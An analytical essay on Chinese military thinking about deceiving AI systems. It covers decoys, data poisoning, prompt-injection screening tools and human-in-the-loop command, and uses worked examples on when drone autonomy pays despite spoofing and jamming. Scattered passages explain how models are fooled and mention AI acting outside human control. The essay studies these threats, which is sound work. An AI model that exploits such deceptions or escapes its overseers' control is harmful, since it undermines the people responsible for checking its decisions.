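Little of this is counter-AI warfare. Deepfakes are meant to change what people believe, although a false video could also mislead software that gathers intelligence from the internet. Jamming disrupts a remotely piloted drone whether or not it carries AI. The table probably understates work against drones, because the researchers left most notices about robots and autonomous vehicles for later reports.

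The notices that come closest to requesting model security are for face-recognition cameras at gates and doors, with "anti-spoofing" features or "liveness" detection. A simple face-recognition system may accept a photograph that an intruder holds up to the camera, so a liveness check looks for signs of a real person, such as depth or movement. These features protect a model against deliberate deception, but suppliers of commercial door locks and payment systems also offer them. Another notice is for AI tools that find cyber backdoors. The researchers list it under network maintenance, so it probably concerns hidden ways into a computer rather than flaws that an enemy has trained into a model.

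In their sections on targeting, sensing, communications and cyber operations, Probasco and colleagues describe no request to test a military model against adversarial examples or check its training data for poisoning. This is weak evidence that the PLA neglects such work, because the study covers only public notices, and a military laboratory could do the testing itself or hire a company in secret. The researchers also did not count requests by technique or task, because many notices were too vague or covered several at once. We therefore can't tell from their report what share of the 9,000 concerned deception of any kind.

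The notices give more detail on what an enemy could attack. The PLA asked for software to collect news, social media posts and business data, predict unrest and political tension, and support strategic decisions. Some notices called for "deep web crawling", which would also collect anything an opponent had planted on the sites it reached. Others sought to combine readings from satellites, drones, radar and sonar to find ships and submarines. Each new system of this kind would let the PLA follow events faster, but it would also give enemies another set of data to falsify. Probasco and colleagues recommend that the United States respond by investing in deception and in ways to defeat sensors.

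The notices do not show how many of these systems exist. Most had fairly small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and the researchers think many were for experiments or prototypes. They could not tell whether a request led to a working product that a unit adopted. They also withheld references to individual notices, which are sensitive and no longer online, so other researchers cannot easily check the wording.

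### What Chinese companies sell

Companies in China advertise equipment for most of the methods that military writers discuss. Besides the radar-vehicle decoys and multispectral covers already described, Singer and Graham found Yangzhou Spark selling camouflage nets and suits, radar-absorbing materials, smoke generators, signature simulators and radar reflectors. A reflector is among the cheapest decoys. Its metal surfaces send a radar beam straight back to its source, so a small object can look as large as a vehicle.

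Other firms sell electronic equipment. Chengdu M&S Electronics lists devices that generate false target signals, decoy rounds against radar, and simulators that play back an enemy's radar and communications signals. Balu Electronics sells simulators that recreate heavy jamming from several sources. Singer and Graham link these products to the idea of tying up an enemy's computers by filling the air with noise. But a signals unit can also use a simulator for the more ordinary purpose of practising keeping its own radios working under jamming, so a purchase would not show which use the buyer intended.

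The software comes mostly from companies with large civilian businesses. Tencent Cloud runs a red-team programme for large models and sells tools that screen a model's inputs and outputs. These tools are meant to stop leaks, tainted data and prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in a text so that the model follows them instead of its user's. Qi'anxin, a cybersecurity company, offers products that simulate attacks on a model and monitor it for tampering. RealAI's RealSafe automatically generates inputs designed to fool a model and measures how well the model withstands them.

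Singer and Graham argue that users of such tools, though the tools are sold for defence, also learn how to attack an opponent's algorithms. Users do learn the general skill, because a tester has to produce a successful attack to find a weakness. But an enemy's model is much harder to probe than one's own, so the tools would help the PLA protect its own systems sooner than they would help it attack an enemy's. Any bank or hospital that uses a language model also has reason to buy them.

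None of these advertisements proves military use. A company may list a product it has never sold, or sells only to film studios or foreign buyers. Better evidence would be a contract award naming the product, or a photograph of a unit using it. Zhu, Liao and Ni do write in the official press that various kinds of new equipment have entered service with camouflage detachments in recent years and made their work much faster, but they name neither a product nor a manufacturer.

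## Human command as a defence against deceived machines

Many Chinese military writers want an officer to be able to overrule an AI system, partly because an enemy may have deceived it. The usual arrangement is a "human in the loop", where a machine can recommend a strike but cannot carry it out until a person approves. Singer and Graham describe this as the PLA's baseline, with people operating the machine, stepping in when it fails and deciding what is morally acceptable. Writers give four reasons for this arrangement, often without distinguishing between them.

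- Deception: an enemy can make the machine wrong, and a person may catch the error.
- Unprovoked error: the machine also fails without an enemy's help, for example through hallucinations and information cocoons.
- Responsibility: only a person can answer for a killing.
- Party command: the PLA belongs to the Communist Party, whose leaders must be able to decide what it does.

A writer's reason for keeping a human in command shows what would persuade that writer to remove the person. A model that no enemy could fool would end the worry about deception, but it might still invent reports. A model that never erred would remove both worries, but no court could try it for killing civilians. A machine that followed Beijing's orders more exactly than any officer would satisfy writers concerned with Party command, even if no person decided when to fire.

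### The reasons in recent texts

In April 2025 *PLA Daily* warned that commanders can slide into dependence on technology and amplify biases in the AI's training data, according to Singer and Graham's summary of the article. Both problems can arise without enemy interference. For instance, a model trained mostly on summer exercises may underestimate how long a winter march takes, and a commander who always accepts its timetable will arrive late. But the article's remedy includes practice against deception, so the warning evidently covers enemy deception as well as unprovoked error.

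Liu Kui of the Army Command College in Nanjing gives more weight to responsibility. Wang and colleagues cite an article that Liu and Qin Fangfei published in *PLA Daily* on 31 December 2024. Liu argues that because an AI model cannot take responsibility, its users must ask it suitable questions, understand its limits and establish who is accountable. Accountability also affects the quality of command, because a staff officer who must answer for a bad plan has a good reason to check the software's figures.

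According to Singer and Graham, Lieutenant General He Lei, a former vice-president of the Academy of Military Science, called in 2024 for tight limits on AI in war and insisted that people keep authority over life and death. This moral demand, in their account, does not depend on how easily an enemy can fool AI, so it would apply equally to a machine that never made a mistake. It is one general's appeal, separate from China's diplomatic positions.

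*作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* ("How can commanders' competence meet the challenge of algorithms?"), a *PLA Daily* article that the *People's Daily* website carried on 3 December 2026, also discusses responsibility. According to its summary, the way to meet the challenge is to reaffirm that human wisdom is irreplaceable in wartime decisions. The summary says algorithms are better at fast calculation, pattern recognition and processing masses of information, while people understand complex situations, see into the nature of war, judge values and bear ultimate responsibility. Of these human strengths, understanding complex situations would help most in catching a deception, but it would help just as much with an innocent error. The summary's case for human command therefore rests more on judgement and responsibility than on the threat of enemy deception.

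Two other articles from *PLA Daily* make broader arguments for caution. *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (November 2026), on uncertainty in command, grants that technology has made the battlefield more transparent, but argues that uncertainty remains in every link of the command chain and is now better hidden. This covers both deception and unprovoked error, which is realistic because an officer who sees a false target on a screen usually can't tell which of the two produced it. *军规先于算法* ("Military rules before algorithms", October 2026) notes that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war through organisation, tactics and command as well as technology. That supports having rules for AI, but not necessarily requiring a person to approve every strike.

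There is little evidence for Party command. *善于向“柔性指挥”要战斗力*, an October 2026 article on "flexible command" from the same newspaper, recommends delegating authority as circumstances change, but on the premise of centralised, unified command, which most armies would accept as ordinary discipline. Wang and colleagues found no PLA article or report devoted to making AI "politically reliable". Over the same period, other Chinese government departments issued several rules on AI-generated content, including penalties for output that defames the PLA. The RAND researchers suggest that PLA writers may assume any AI they use is politically reliable, and recommend examining whether this assumption holds.

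Party command may still matter greatly to China's leaders, who do not need to argue for it in a newspaper. But it requires control from the top, which does not clearly support an officer's right to overrule a machine. A lieutenant colonel who rejects advice from a system that headquarters has approved is acting independently, which a centralised army may not welcome.

### The argument from deception

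Of the four reasons, deception makes human control a military advantage as well as a moral or political duty. Laid out in steps, the argument has three premises:

1. An enemy can make the AI wrong.
2. A trained officer can notice that it is wrong.
3. The officer can notice in time to change the decision.

If all three are true, a force that lets officers overrule its AI will be deceived less often than one that does not.

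The claim that an enemy can make the AI wrong is the easiest to accept. Decoys, false signals and adversarial examples have all fooled recognition software, at least in a laboratory, and they need to work only sometimes for the claim to hold. China's opponents are also thinking about particular systems. In the Taiwanese navy's journal, 張 names 戰顱 ("war skull") and 先知 ("prophet") among the Chinese decision systems that might work out where hidden ships are. Such software estimates positions from limited evidence, so a little false evidence can have a large effect on its estimates.

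### Whether an officer would notice

The main objection is that the officer often sees only what the deceived sensors and software report. In the November 2026 article on how AI changes perception in war, Zhang and Meng propose a division of labour, "the human brain judges quality, the machine judges quantity" (人脑定性、机器定量), in which people concentrate on strategic judgement, weighing values and creative thinking. In the same article, algorithms choose what the commander sees. If the software ranks a false brigade first and discards the report that would have exposed it, the commander may reason well and still attack an empty field.

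The title of Liu and Qin's article refers to the "brain in a vat", a philosophical thought experiment in which a brain kept alive in a tank receives false signals and cannot tell that its world is unreal. An officer in a bunker with a single screen would find it almost as hard to tell that the information on it was false.

An officer needs evidence beyond the picture that fooled the AI to screen out decoys. Suppose an AI recommends 100 targets, of which 70 are real and 30 are decoys. An officer who also hears from patrols near the targets might approve 90 per cent of the real ones and 20 per cent of the decoys. That leaves 63 real targets and 6 decoys, so the share of decoys falls from 30 per cent to about 9 per cent. An officer who has only the AI's picture cannot tell the two apart and might approve 90 per cent of each. That leaves 63 real targets and 27 decoys, so the force fires fewer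 missiles, but 30 per cent of its targets are still decoys.

The result depends on how the officer's approval rate for real targets compares with the rate for decoys, as it does for a classifier that sorts guns from decoys. The officer with the patrols is 4.5 times as likely to approve a real target as a decoy, while the officer with only the screen is equally likely to approve either.

Other evidence can come from an officer's knowledge of how armies behave as well as from sensors. That knowledge was enough for the exercise controllers to spot the camouflage detachment's false battery. People are probably most useful against adversarial examples, because a person may still recognise a tank whose painted pattern makes a model misread it. A realistic inflatable gun, however, is likely to fool both people and models.

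Some of what PLA writers want from AI makes its output harder for people to check. Zhang and Meng value algorithms that find links people can hardly detect, and write that perception will expand from what people can "understand" to what machines can "calculate". An officer has no direct way to confirm a link that only the machine can find. Wang and colleagues report that Chinese scholars expect AI to make errors unlike human ones, which users may overlook because they are hard to imagine. An officer used to correcting lieutenants will look for a wrong map reference, but may not think to check whether the software has classified a greenhouse as a radar station because of the pattern of its roof.

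Asking another headquarters may not help either, because in the system Zhang and Meng describe, software gives every node the same continuously updated picture of the battle, a "battlefield film".

The PLA has also long doubted its own officers. It uses the phrase "five incapables" for what many of them struggle to do, which Wang and colleagues list as judging a situation independently, understanding the intent of higher authorities, making operational decisions, deploying forces and managing unexpected events. An officer needs several of these abilities at once to recognise that a machine has been deceived. The Foreign Policy Research Institute relies on this weakness when it advises making Chinese planning software unreliable.

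An enemy can also deceive the officer directly. Some Chinese scholars whom Wang and colleagues cite worry that AI-generated disinformation could disrupt the PLA's judgement and strategic decisions. Still, a person in the loop makes the enemy's task harder, because the same lie then has to work on both a model and an officer, which respond to different cues.

### Whether there is time

Even an officer who can recognise a deception may do so too late. *PLA Daily* (2021) described decisions based only on commanders' experience as slow, citing an OODA loop that had shrunk from about three days in the 1991 Gulf War to almost nothing for armed drones in 2020.

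The number of decisions matters as well as the speed of each one. Suppose the officer with the patrols needs 36 seconds to check each recommendation, and so can check 100 in an hour. If the AI produces 200 in that hour, again with 140 real targets and 60 decoys, and the officer checks a random half, the officer approves 63 real targets and 6 decoys. The other 100 recommendations contain 70 real targets and 30 decoys, and somebody must decide in advance what happens to them.

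If the force fires on unchecked targets, it attacks 169 in all, of which 36, or 21 per cent, are decoys. Holding fire on them cuts the share of decoys to 9 per cent but spares 70 real targets. An enemy can therefore weaken human control without fooling the human, by producing more objects to check. The force could add officers, but each would need separate evidence, and the patrols that gather it are scarcer than the screens officers use.

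How far this applies depends on how much time a decision allows. A crew facing an incoming missile may have seconds, whereas a staff planning a landing usually has days to compare the AI's forecast with photographs, prisoners' statements and its own sense of what the enemy would do.

### Training officers to overrule the machine

The April 2025 article in *PLA Daily* proposed teaching commanders when to trust AI and when to overrule it. According to Singer and Graham, it recommended adding deception to simulations and running war games with humans and machines, so that operators could practise spotting and rejecting bad advice. Later commentary described war games that include the enemy's behaviour and quickly generate courses of action. Instructors could then see when an officer overruled an algorithm that was wrong, and the officer could explain why.

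An instructor might insert a false tank battalion into the data that the AI receives. The AI recommends sending the reserve to meet it, and the officer accepts or refuses. The instructor knows where the real tanks are, so can record afterwards whether the officer was right. The officer's explanation matters because an officer may refuse good advice for a bad reason, or bad advice by luck. Other officers can learn from a reason such as "The battalion has sent no fuel trucks forward", but not from "I never trust the computer".

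A fair test has to include sound advice as well as bad. Suppose three officers each receive 40 recommendations, 10 of which the instructor has made wrong.

| Officer | Wrong advice overruled (of 10) | Right advice overruled (of 30) | Mistakes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Overrules selectively | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Distrusts the AI | 10 | 15 | 15 |

An instructor who counted only the errors caught would give the distrustful officer the highest mark, even though that officer made more mistakes than the one who accepted everything.

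Training can also make officers too suspicious, because instructors will probably insert deception more often than it occurs in war. In the exercise, a quarter of the advice was wrong. If only 20 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong in a real campaign, the selective officer, working at the same rates, would catch 16 of them but also overrule 98 sound ones. With the four missed errors, that makes 102 mistakes, compared with 20 for an officer who accepted everything. This caution may still be worthwhile if the errors it catches would have led to attacks on friendly ships and overruling sound advice causes only a few minutes' delay. An enemy could exploit the suspicion by letting the PLA discover a few deceptions so that its officers distrust accurate information too.

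The later commentary also called for "cognitive consistency" between the operator and the AI. Singer and Graham do not define the term, but it probably means that the two should interpret a situation in compatible ways. This would make the AI's advice easier to follow and its reasoning easier to question. But if the two interpreted every situation the same way, the operator could no longer catch what the AI had missed.

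Other PLA authors would begin with general education. Wang and colleagues describe proposals for a standard set of AI courses and a library of teaching cases on tasks that people and machines share. One group of authors suggests temporarily assigning soldiers to large national construction projects that use AI, to gain experience working with it. Researchers are also studying how software should present its options, for example by adjusting them to the level of uncertainty. Such displays could warn an officer that evidence is weak, but they offer less protection against a good deception, because a deceived model's confidence score may be high even when its output is wrong.

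How much of this training takes place is unclear. Singer and Graham write that PLA leaders already drill their teams to spot errors by their own machines, but most of their evidence is recommendations in newspaper articles. They also mention recent guidance on how units must collect, label and track data, with rules that feed into training scenarios, reviews after exercises and performance scores. Units that follow it may be building the records this training needs. Singer and Graham do not name the guidance or a unit that uses it, and give no figures on whether trained officers catch more deceptions than others.

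### Fear of the enemy and fear of the machine

PLA authors write far more about what an enemy might do to their AI than about what the AI might do by itself. In the RAND survey, Wang and colleagues found that PLA publications from January 2024 to July 2025 paid little attention to several dangers that foreign specialists often discuss, including AI acting outside human control, crisis escalation, political instability and the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

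RAND's researchers could not determine why. PLA researchers may be uninterested in these dangers, underrate them, discuss them only in secret journals, or leave them to civilians. Some civilians have written about them, and RAND's example is an AI safety framework that China's internet regulator published in September 2025. RAND also relied on engineering journals, which probably explains part of the gap, since an engineer writing about how drones should divide up targets has little reason to discuss how a war might spread.

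The military texts in RAND's survey that discuss war and instability tend to blame the United States. In September 2024 Pei Shuai, Shi Haiming and Huo Jianglei wrote in *PLA Daily* that an unnamed "hegemonic country" would intervene abroad more readily once it had deployed autonomous weapons widely. In February 2025 Junzhengping Studio, one of the PLA's official social media accounts, condemned Google for loosening its limits on military uses of AI and spoke of opening "Pandora's box". Both texts describe AI as dangerous mainly when a rival uses it.

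In May 2020 *PLA Daily*, the PLA's newspaper, warned that human supervision might weaken greatly or disappear, from tactics up to strategic decisions. In the article's scenario, an AI system chose targets from missile silos to aircraft carriers as soon as war began. The other side would have less time to respond, both sides would be more tempted to strike first, and a strategic misjudgement could be devastating. The article also called the competition a prisoner's dilemma, in which each great power adopts AI it knows is unreliable because it fears falling behind.

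Takagi found similar concerns in 2023. *PLA Daily* articles warned that uncrewed weapons might act against their operators' intentions and made unintended first strikes more likely, and that military operations might outpace political leaders and escalate a war nobody wanted. Some argued for a human in the loop because AI has no ethics or empathy, does not understand the laws of war and might kill innocent people indiscriminately. Takagi concluded that the PLA was deeply aware of the dangers. RAND's finding therefore describes the journals and articles in its sample well, but it does not show that Chinese officers have never considered escalation or loss of control.

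Even in 2020 and 2023, "losing control" mostly meant a weapon that malfunctioned or a war that moved too fast. One of the articles Takagi read called for preventing flaws in design and manufacture. Foreign specialists who write about uncontrolled AI often mean instead a system that pursues aims nobody gave it. An officer's power to refuse advice protects against faulty recommendations, but not against a system that acts without permission. An army would need to guard against that danger with limits built into its weapons and networks, such as a switch that cuts off power whatever the software does.

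Li Hao and Du Yanbo argued in 2022 that reforms based on a vague understanding of AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the PLA. They feared that the army would trust AI too much without understanding it well enough. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of 140 Chinese articles from 1988 to 2022, quotes them as a rare exception, since nearly all the other articles urged China to hurry. The study selected articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles, which probably favoured enthusiasts.

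Military texts published after the period RAND studied do not clearly differ from earlier ones on this point. The *PLA Daily* articles of late 2026 on command are mainly about uncertainty, rules, delegation and human judgement. Sheng, Liang and Song come closest to a fear of losing control when they warn of failures that spread through a whole force, but an enemy causes all the dangers they list. A November 2026 essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, did discuss AI escaping human constraints, but *Qiushi* is not a military publication.

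## Faster autonomy as the answer to jamming and deception

To overrule a deceived machine, an officer needs time to think and a working link to the weapon, and an enemy can take away both. Other Chinese military writers therefore want machines to do more by themselves. Their two arguments are that a force that decides fast enough can strike before the enemy's deception is ready, and that a weapon that makes its own decisions has no link for the enemy to jam. Few of the writers want to remove people altogether, and most praise speed or independence without mentioning deception.

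### Striking before the deception is ready

Deception takes time to prepare. Suppose a gun crew needs five minutes after firing to drive away, and another ten to put an inflatable gun in its place. An enemy who can find and hit the real gun within four minutes destroys it. One who takes eight minutes hits empty ground, and one who takes twenty hits the dummy. The fastest attacker doesn't need software that recognises decoys, because there is no decoy yet. Speed also helps against jamming, since a jammer has to detect a signal before disrupting it, and a short transmission may be over by then.

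Faster autonomy works only against deceptions that begin after the attack has started. A dummy gun that the crew inflated the night before will fool a fast attacker as easily as a slow one, and poisoned training data may have been in place for years.

Chinese writers have also recommended speed as protection. In a *PLA Daily* article of May 2021, Lu Feng and Liu Zhichao advise a force that has just attacked to scatter before the enemy can complete an OODA loop. They also recommend striking first at the enemy's bases, ports and airfields, which would destroy many weapons before the enemy could use them.

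Others expect machines to provide the speed. A contributor to *PLA Daily* (2020) wrote that informatized war keeps "people in the loop" while intelligentized war puts "data in the loop". The contributor wanted software to do most of the intelligence sorting, with people assisting. Two months later, another contributor to *PLA Daily* (2020) announced an age of "instant kills" (秒杀), in which finding a target means destroying it and electronic information moves through the OODA loop automatically at the speed of light.

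Major General Zeng Haiqing of the Henan Provincial Military District used the same phrase in *PLA Daily* on 2 May 2024. According to Wang and colleagues' RAND survey, Zeng wrote that intelligent combat systems can see, understand, learn and think, and so shorten the loop. He wanted cheap uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and submarines to divide tasks among themselves, slip through defences and attack in numbers too large to stop. Zeng is one of the most senior officers to have made this case in public, but provincial military districts deal mainly with recruitment, reserves and mobilisation, so he was not describing weapons he commanded.

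Gao and Chen explain more exactly where the time would be saved. They are from an air defence brigade of the Eastern Theatre Command, which faces Taiwan. In their 2025 article, which Wang and colleagues quote, commanders no longer assign targets to units in advance. Instead, they issue a list of targets that changes as the battle does. Software compares the available weapons and the damage each would do, assigns the strikes and "autonomously" closes the kill chain. Gao and Chen call this order dispatch, and it resembles how a ride-hailing app matches passengers with drivers. Jamming one battery would matter less, because the software could give its target to another.

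### From three days to almost nothing

The best-known Chinese figures on the speed of war come from *警惕智能化作战新挑战* ("Beware the new challenges of intelligentized operations") by Li Shihua, Zhang Zhichang and Cao Xinhu (2021), which appeared on the same page as Lu and Liu's article.

| War | Length of the OODA loop |
|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | About 3 days |
| Kosovo, 1999 | About 3 hours |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 19 minutes |
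| Iraq, 2003 | 10 minutes |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Almost real time, for armed drones |

Li, Zhang and Cao give no source for these figures and don't say when the clock starts or stops. The rows probably measure different things. Three days is a plausible time for a whole coalition to plan a day's air strikes, while the figure for 2020 describes single drones that carry both a camera and a weapon. An air force could own such drones and still need three days to plan its campaign, so it would fit both the first row and the last.

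The general trend is probably real, since better sensors and data links shorten the time between seeing a target and hitting it. But the series is weak evidence for AI, because the loop had already shrunk from 4,320 minutes to 10 by 2003, before armies had the kind of recognition software that PLA writers now discuss. The last row also doesn't show that people have to leave the loop. The crew of a remotely piloted drone can watch a target on video and fire within seconds, so a strike can be almost immediate and still have a person's approval.

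Lu and Liu also discuss Kosovo in their article, as a success for the slower side. They write that the Yugoslav army hid its equipment in mountains and forests and kept more than 80 per cent of its fighting strength through 78 days of NATO bombing. If both articles are right, a three-hour loop did not protect NATO against simple concealment.

Li, Zhang and Cao wrote that the more autonomous a machine is, the greater its hidden risks, and they were not recommending autonomy. They predicted that intelligentized war would produce its own countermeasures, which they called "data luring" (数据诱骗战) and "algorithm countering" (算法制衡战).

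In *人工智能重塑现代战争指挥保障体系*, a *PLA Daily* article of 12 October, Li Jianping and Ji Fengzhu (2026) of the National Defense University give a more recent example of speed winning. They cite reports that a team of ten Ukrainian drone operators defeated two NATO infantry battalions in a mock battle during the exercise Hedgehog 2025. The team used Delta, a Ukrainian system that combines drone video, satellite pictures and information from the internet into one picture of the battlefield. This is good evidence for the value of sharing information quickly. But people were running the drones, so it is weak evidence of how the drones would perform without them.

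How much a force gains by removing the officer depends on how long the rest of the kill chain takes. If identifying a target takes two minutes, choosing a weapon one, approval one and the missile's flight six, removing the approval cuts the total from ten minutes to nine. But if a ship has 20 seconds to stop an incoming missile, a five-second approval takes up a quarter of that time. Speed is therefore a much stronger argument for removing the officer in close defence than in planned attacks on distant targets.

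### A race between armies and a contest between algorithms

Several writers in 2026 describe intelligentization as a race. In the November column that compared intelligentization to an exam question that goes to whoever answers first, 张 warns that an army that falls even slightly behind will find it very hard to catch up, and that failing to answer is the greatest risk. An article on the *People's Daily* website in January, which Chinascope summarised in English, called for faster and more adaptable command processes and treated data and algorithms as decisive in battle. Yang and Gao had predicted in 2021 that whichever side falls behind in intelligent methods will lose, and that people will have far less to do in the loop.

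An army can win the race to adopt AI without giving its machines more freedom. 张 writes about how quickly armies adopt AI, over years, while the argument for autonomy is about how quickly a system decides, in seconds. An army could be the first to give every brigade an excellent planning program and still require an officer to sign each plan. 张 recommends connecting the data, training people who understand both algorithms and tactics, and testing new equipment against real opposition. These steps take patience, and some would expose errors that an army in a hurry would miss.

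The predicted contest between algorithms is a better reason for autonomy. Pei and Shi, the National Defense University scholars who forecast in January that drones would routinely fight drones, also expected the tempo of operations to multiply and "discovery means destruction" to become normal. Once both sides use software to attack and defend, deception speeds up too. An enemy jammer run by software might change its method every second. An officer who needs ten seconds to choose a response would always be responding to a method the jammer had dropped about nine seconds earlier. Only another program could keep up, and the officer could at most decide beforehand what that program was allowed to do.

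*Autonomous Battlefield* (Cheung and McReynolds, 2025), a Jamestown Foundation study of what Chinese military experts learned from the war in Ukraine, found that some experts wanted AI at the core of anti-drone operations, while others saw it mainly as an aid for coordinating defences and identifying drones. Cheung and McReynolds could not tell which view would prevail in the PLA.

### When the link is cut

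Jamming gives a simpler argument for autonomy. A drone that needs permission by radio to attack can't do so once the enemy jams its link. To finish its mission without the link, it must be able to navigate on its own and, if its target can move, choose what to hit.

In *自行导航无人机发展势头迅猛*, a March *PLA Daily* article, Zhang Aifeng, Wang Yiyang and Liu Yiao (2026) call electronic warfare the most direct reason for the rapid development of drones that navigate without outside signals. In Ukraine, jamming destroyed a great many drones that relied on satellites and radio. The article cites foreign think tanks that used photographs and video to count at least 15 American-made RQ-20 drones destroyed and 11 captured by Russia up to October 2024. Zhang, Wang and Liu attribute many of these losses to electronic warfare.

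Zhang, Wang and Liu describe a new kind of drone that uses inertial sensors to estimate its movement and a camera to compare the ground below with a stored map. The US Army tested this on its Black Widow reconnaissance drone, which was off by about seven metres on average along a 2.7-kilometre route. The American V-BAT is more autonomous. When an enemy jams its satellite signal, it maps its surroundings in three dimensions, plans a new route and makes some decisions for itself. Zhang, Wang and Liu call autonomous combat the highest level of uncrewed warfare, and self-navigation an important step towards it.

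Self-navigation does not have to lead to that next step. A drone that can find a bridge without satellites doesn't need to judge whether to attack it, because a person chose the bridge before take-off. The argument for deciding on board applies to targets that nobody could choose in advance, such as a convoy somewhere along a road. Li and Ji write that Russia's Geran-2 and Lancet drones carry recognition software, so commanders need only mark out an area and set conditions before the drones search and attack by themselves. But Li and Ji mention this as a way to save manpower and don't connect it with jamming.

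An army can also avoid jamming and keep the human operator by sending commands to a drone through an optical fibre, where a radio jammer can't interrupt them. Cheung and McReynolds report that Chinese analysts have followed Russia's use of small drones of this kind, including one that destroyed an American-made Abrams tank in the Kursk region. Zhang, Wang and Liu object that the length of the fibre limits the drone's range, that these drones can carry little, and that the enemy may find the operators. These objections are fair for attacks far behind the front, but over short distances the fibre gives an army most of the protection against jamming that it wants from autonomy.

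Experience in Ukraine since then favours autonomy at longer ranges. RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a Singaporean commentary, reports that Ukraine has used semi-autonomous drones with AI on a large scale against Russian supply convoys since late 2025, and that this has begun to shift the initiative in its favour. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s newest drones don’t need Starlink* (2026), the newest models find their own targets, leaving nothing to jam. Russia has deployed more jammers to protect its supply lines, and Ukraine now hunts them with drones. An army can also lose its links without jamming, as Russian forces did in February 2026 when Starlink disabled thousands of stolen and smuggled satellite terminals they were using.

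Wang and colleagues had written in March that people still flew most drones in Ukraine by hand. That may still be true of the total, which includes many small drones used near the front, but it no longer shows that the technology is immature. But a drone without a link can still be deceived through its camera. The Ukrainian reports concern convoys on roads, where a lorry is fairly easy to recognise and hard to imitate with a moving dummy.

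There is much less evidence of Chinese success. In the PLA publications they read, Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up the OODA loop or make machines cooperate. They do mention a test of control software, reported on Chinese television in January 2026, in which one operator at the National University of Defense Technology controlled more than 200 drones that flew in formation and divided up their tasks. They mention no jamming in the test. Cheung and McReynolds repeat a claim that 200 small drones launched from China's large Jiutian drone kept 95 per cent of their formation under heavy interference in Syria. The claim comes from a post on Baijiahao, a Chinese blogging platform, so it deserves little weight.

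### When autonomy pays

Whether a jammed force should let its drones decide alone depends on how often the enemy deceives them and how much harm a wrong strike does. An example with invented figures shows how these two factors are connected.

A drone that needs remote approval can act in only 30 per cent of its encounters with possible targets, because the enemy jams the rest. When it does act, it is right 95 per cent of the time. An autonomous drone acts in every encounter. It is right 90 per cent of the time if nobody interferes, but the enemy spoofs it, meaning shows it something false, in a share p of encounters. Its chance of being right is then 0.9 − 0.5p. A right strike counts as 1, a wrong one as −c, and no strike as 0. The average scores per encounter are:

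remote approval: 0.3 × (0.95 − 0.05c) = 0.285 − 0.015c

autonomy: (0.9 − 0.5p) − c(0.1 + 0.5p) = 0.9 − 0.1c − 0.5p(1 + c)

Autonomy scores higher as long as

p < (1.23 − 0.17c) / (1 + c)

If a wrong strike does as much harm as a right one does good (c = 1), autonomy is the better choice until the enemy spoofs about 53 per cent of encounters. If it does three times as much harm (c = 3), autonomy is better only below 18 per cent. Above about c = 7.2, autonomy is the worse choice even if the enemy never spoofs. A strike on an empty field does little harm beyond wasting a drone, but a strike on a hospital or a friendly ship could easily do more harm than seven successful strikes do good.

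Link quality matters just as much. The next table varies only the share of encounters in which the remotely approved drone can act.

| Approved drone can act in | Autonomy wins if c = 1 and spoofing is below | Autonomy wins if c = 3 and spoofing is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of encounters | 71% | 26% |
| 30% | 53% | 18% |
| 50% | 35% | 10% |
| 80% | 8% | Never |

An army that fears its own drones' mistakes has little reason to risk autonomy when its link to them works 80 per cent of the time. It has a strong reason to spend on better radios, fibre and frequency hopping before it spends anything on autonomy.

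The example assumes that spoofing never affects the person who approves the strike. This favours human control, since the operator may be looking at the same picture as the drone. If spoofing reduced the operator's accuracy by as much as the drone's, the break-even points in the 30 per cent case would rise to about 76 per cent for c = 1 and 26 per cent for c = 3. The example also assumes that holding fire loses nothing. That is roughly true for a drone looking for lorries, but a ship may be lost if its defence system holds fire. If every missed chance lost as much as a correct strike gains, the break-even point for c = 3 would rise from 18 to 53 per cent.

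The example also leaves out a third design, a drone that asks for approval when the link works and decides alone when it doesn't. With these figures it always does better than full autonomy, because approved strikes are more accurate than unapproved ones. It also does better than the drone that always waits if its unapproved decisions have a positive expected value, which requires a spoofing rate below 80 per cent for c = 1 and below 30 per cent for c = 3. An enemy who understood this design would jam the link to make the drone decide alone, then show it a decoy. Spoofing would then be most common when nobody could check the drone's decision.

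### Faster mistakes and predictable machines

Deciding faster helps a force when its decisions are right, but it also lets more errors through before anyone notices them. Suppose an enemy has planted a flaw that makes a model choose a false target in one decision out of 20, and people need an hour to notice. A staff that makes a decision every six minutes makes ten in that time, and on average half of one is wrong. A system that decides every six seconds makes 600, and on average 30 are wrong. Li and Ji warn that as algorithms do more of the assessment of strikes, their speed magnifies the consequences of misjudgement, and they want human review and a traceable chain of responsibility to develop alongside the software. Their article also predicts a future of distributed systems that repair themselves, but at least these two supporters of faster command do not regard speed as a substitute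 for checking.

An enemy can also study how an autonomous weapon behaves. The weapon's software will often react to the same situation in the same way, and thousands of drones may carry identical copies. In the calculation, p was fixed, but it can rise as the enemy learns. If spoofing works in 10 per cent of encounters in the first week and 30 per cent in the third, and a wrong strike does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the force should have switched off its drones' autonomy at some point between those weeks. To do that, it would have had to notice the change, which is difficult when the drones have no link for reporting back.

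The Taiwanese writer 張 warns that PLA decision software could outpace Taiwan's navy in making decisions and predict its asymmetric moves. He proposes feeding the software false data and giving Taiwan's own commanders AI tools within a system that lets them act on a general mission without waiting for detailed orders. A faster Chinese system would therefore probably attract more deception, at least from an opponent who followed this advice.

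Wang and colleagues doubt that existing AI can safely speed up every step. They consider it well suited to observing and identifying targets but less suited to tactical decisions, because the models of late 2025 lacked a reliable understanding of physics, cause and effect, and the risks of an action. They warn that relying too heavily on brittle software to approve strikes would give an enemy new weaknesses to exploit. AI has improved since then and may now be better suited to tactical decisions, but an enemy would still have reason to look for its mistakes.

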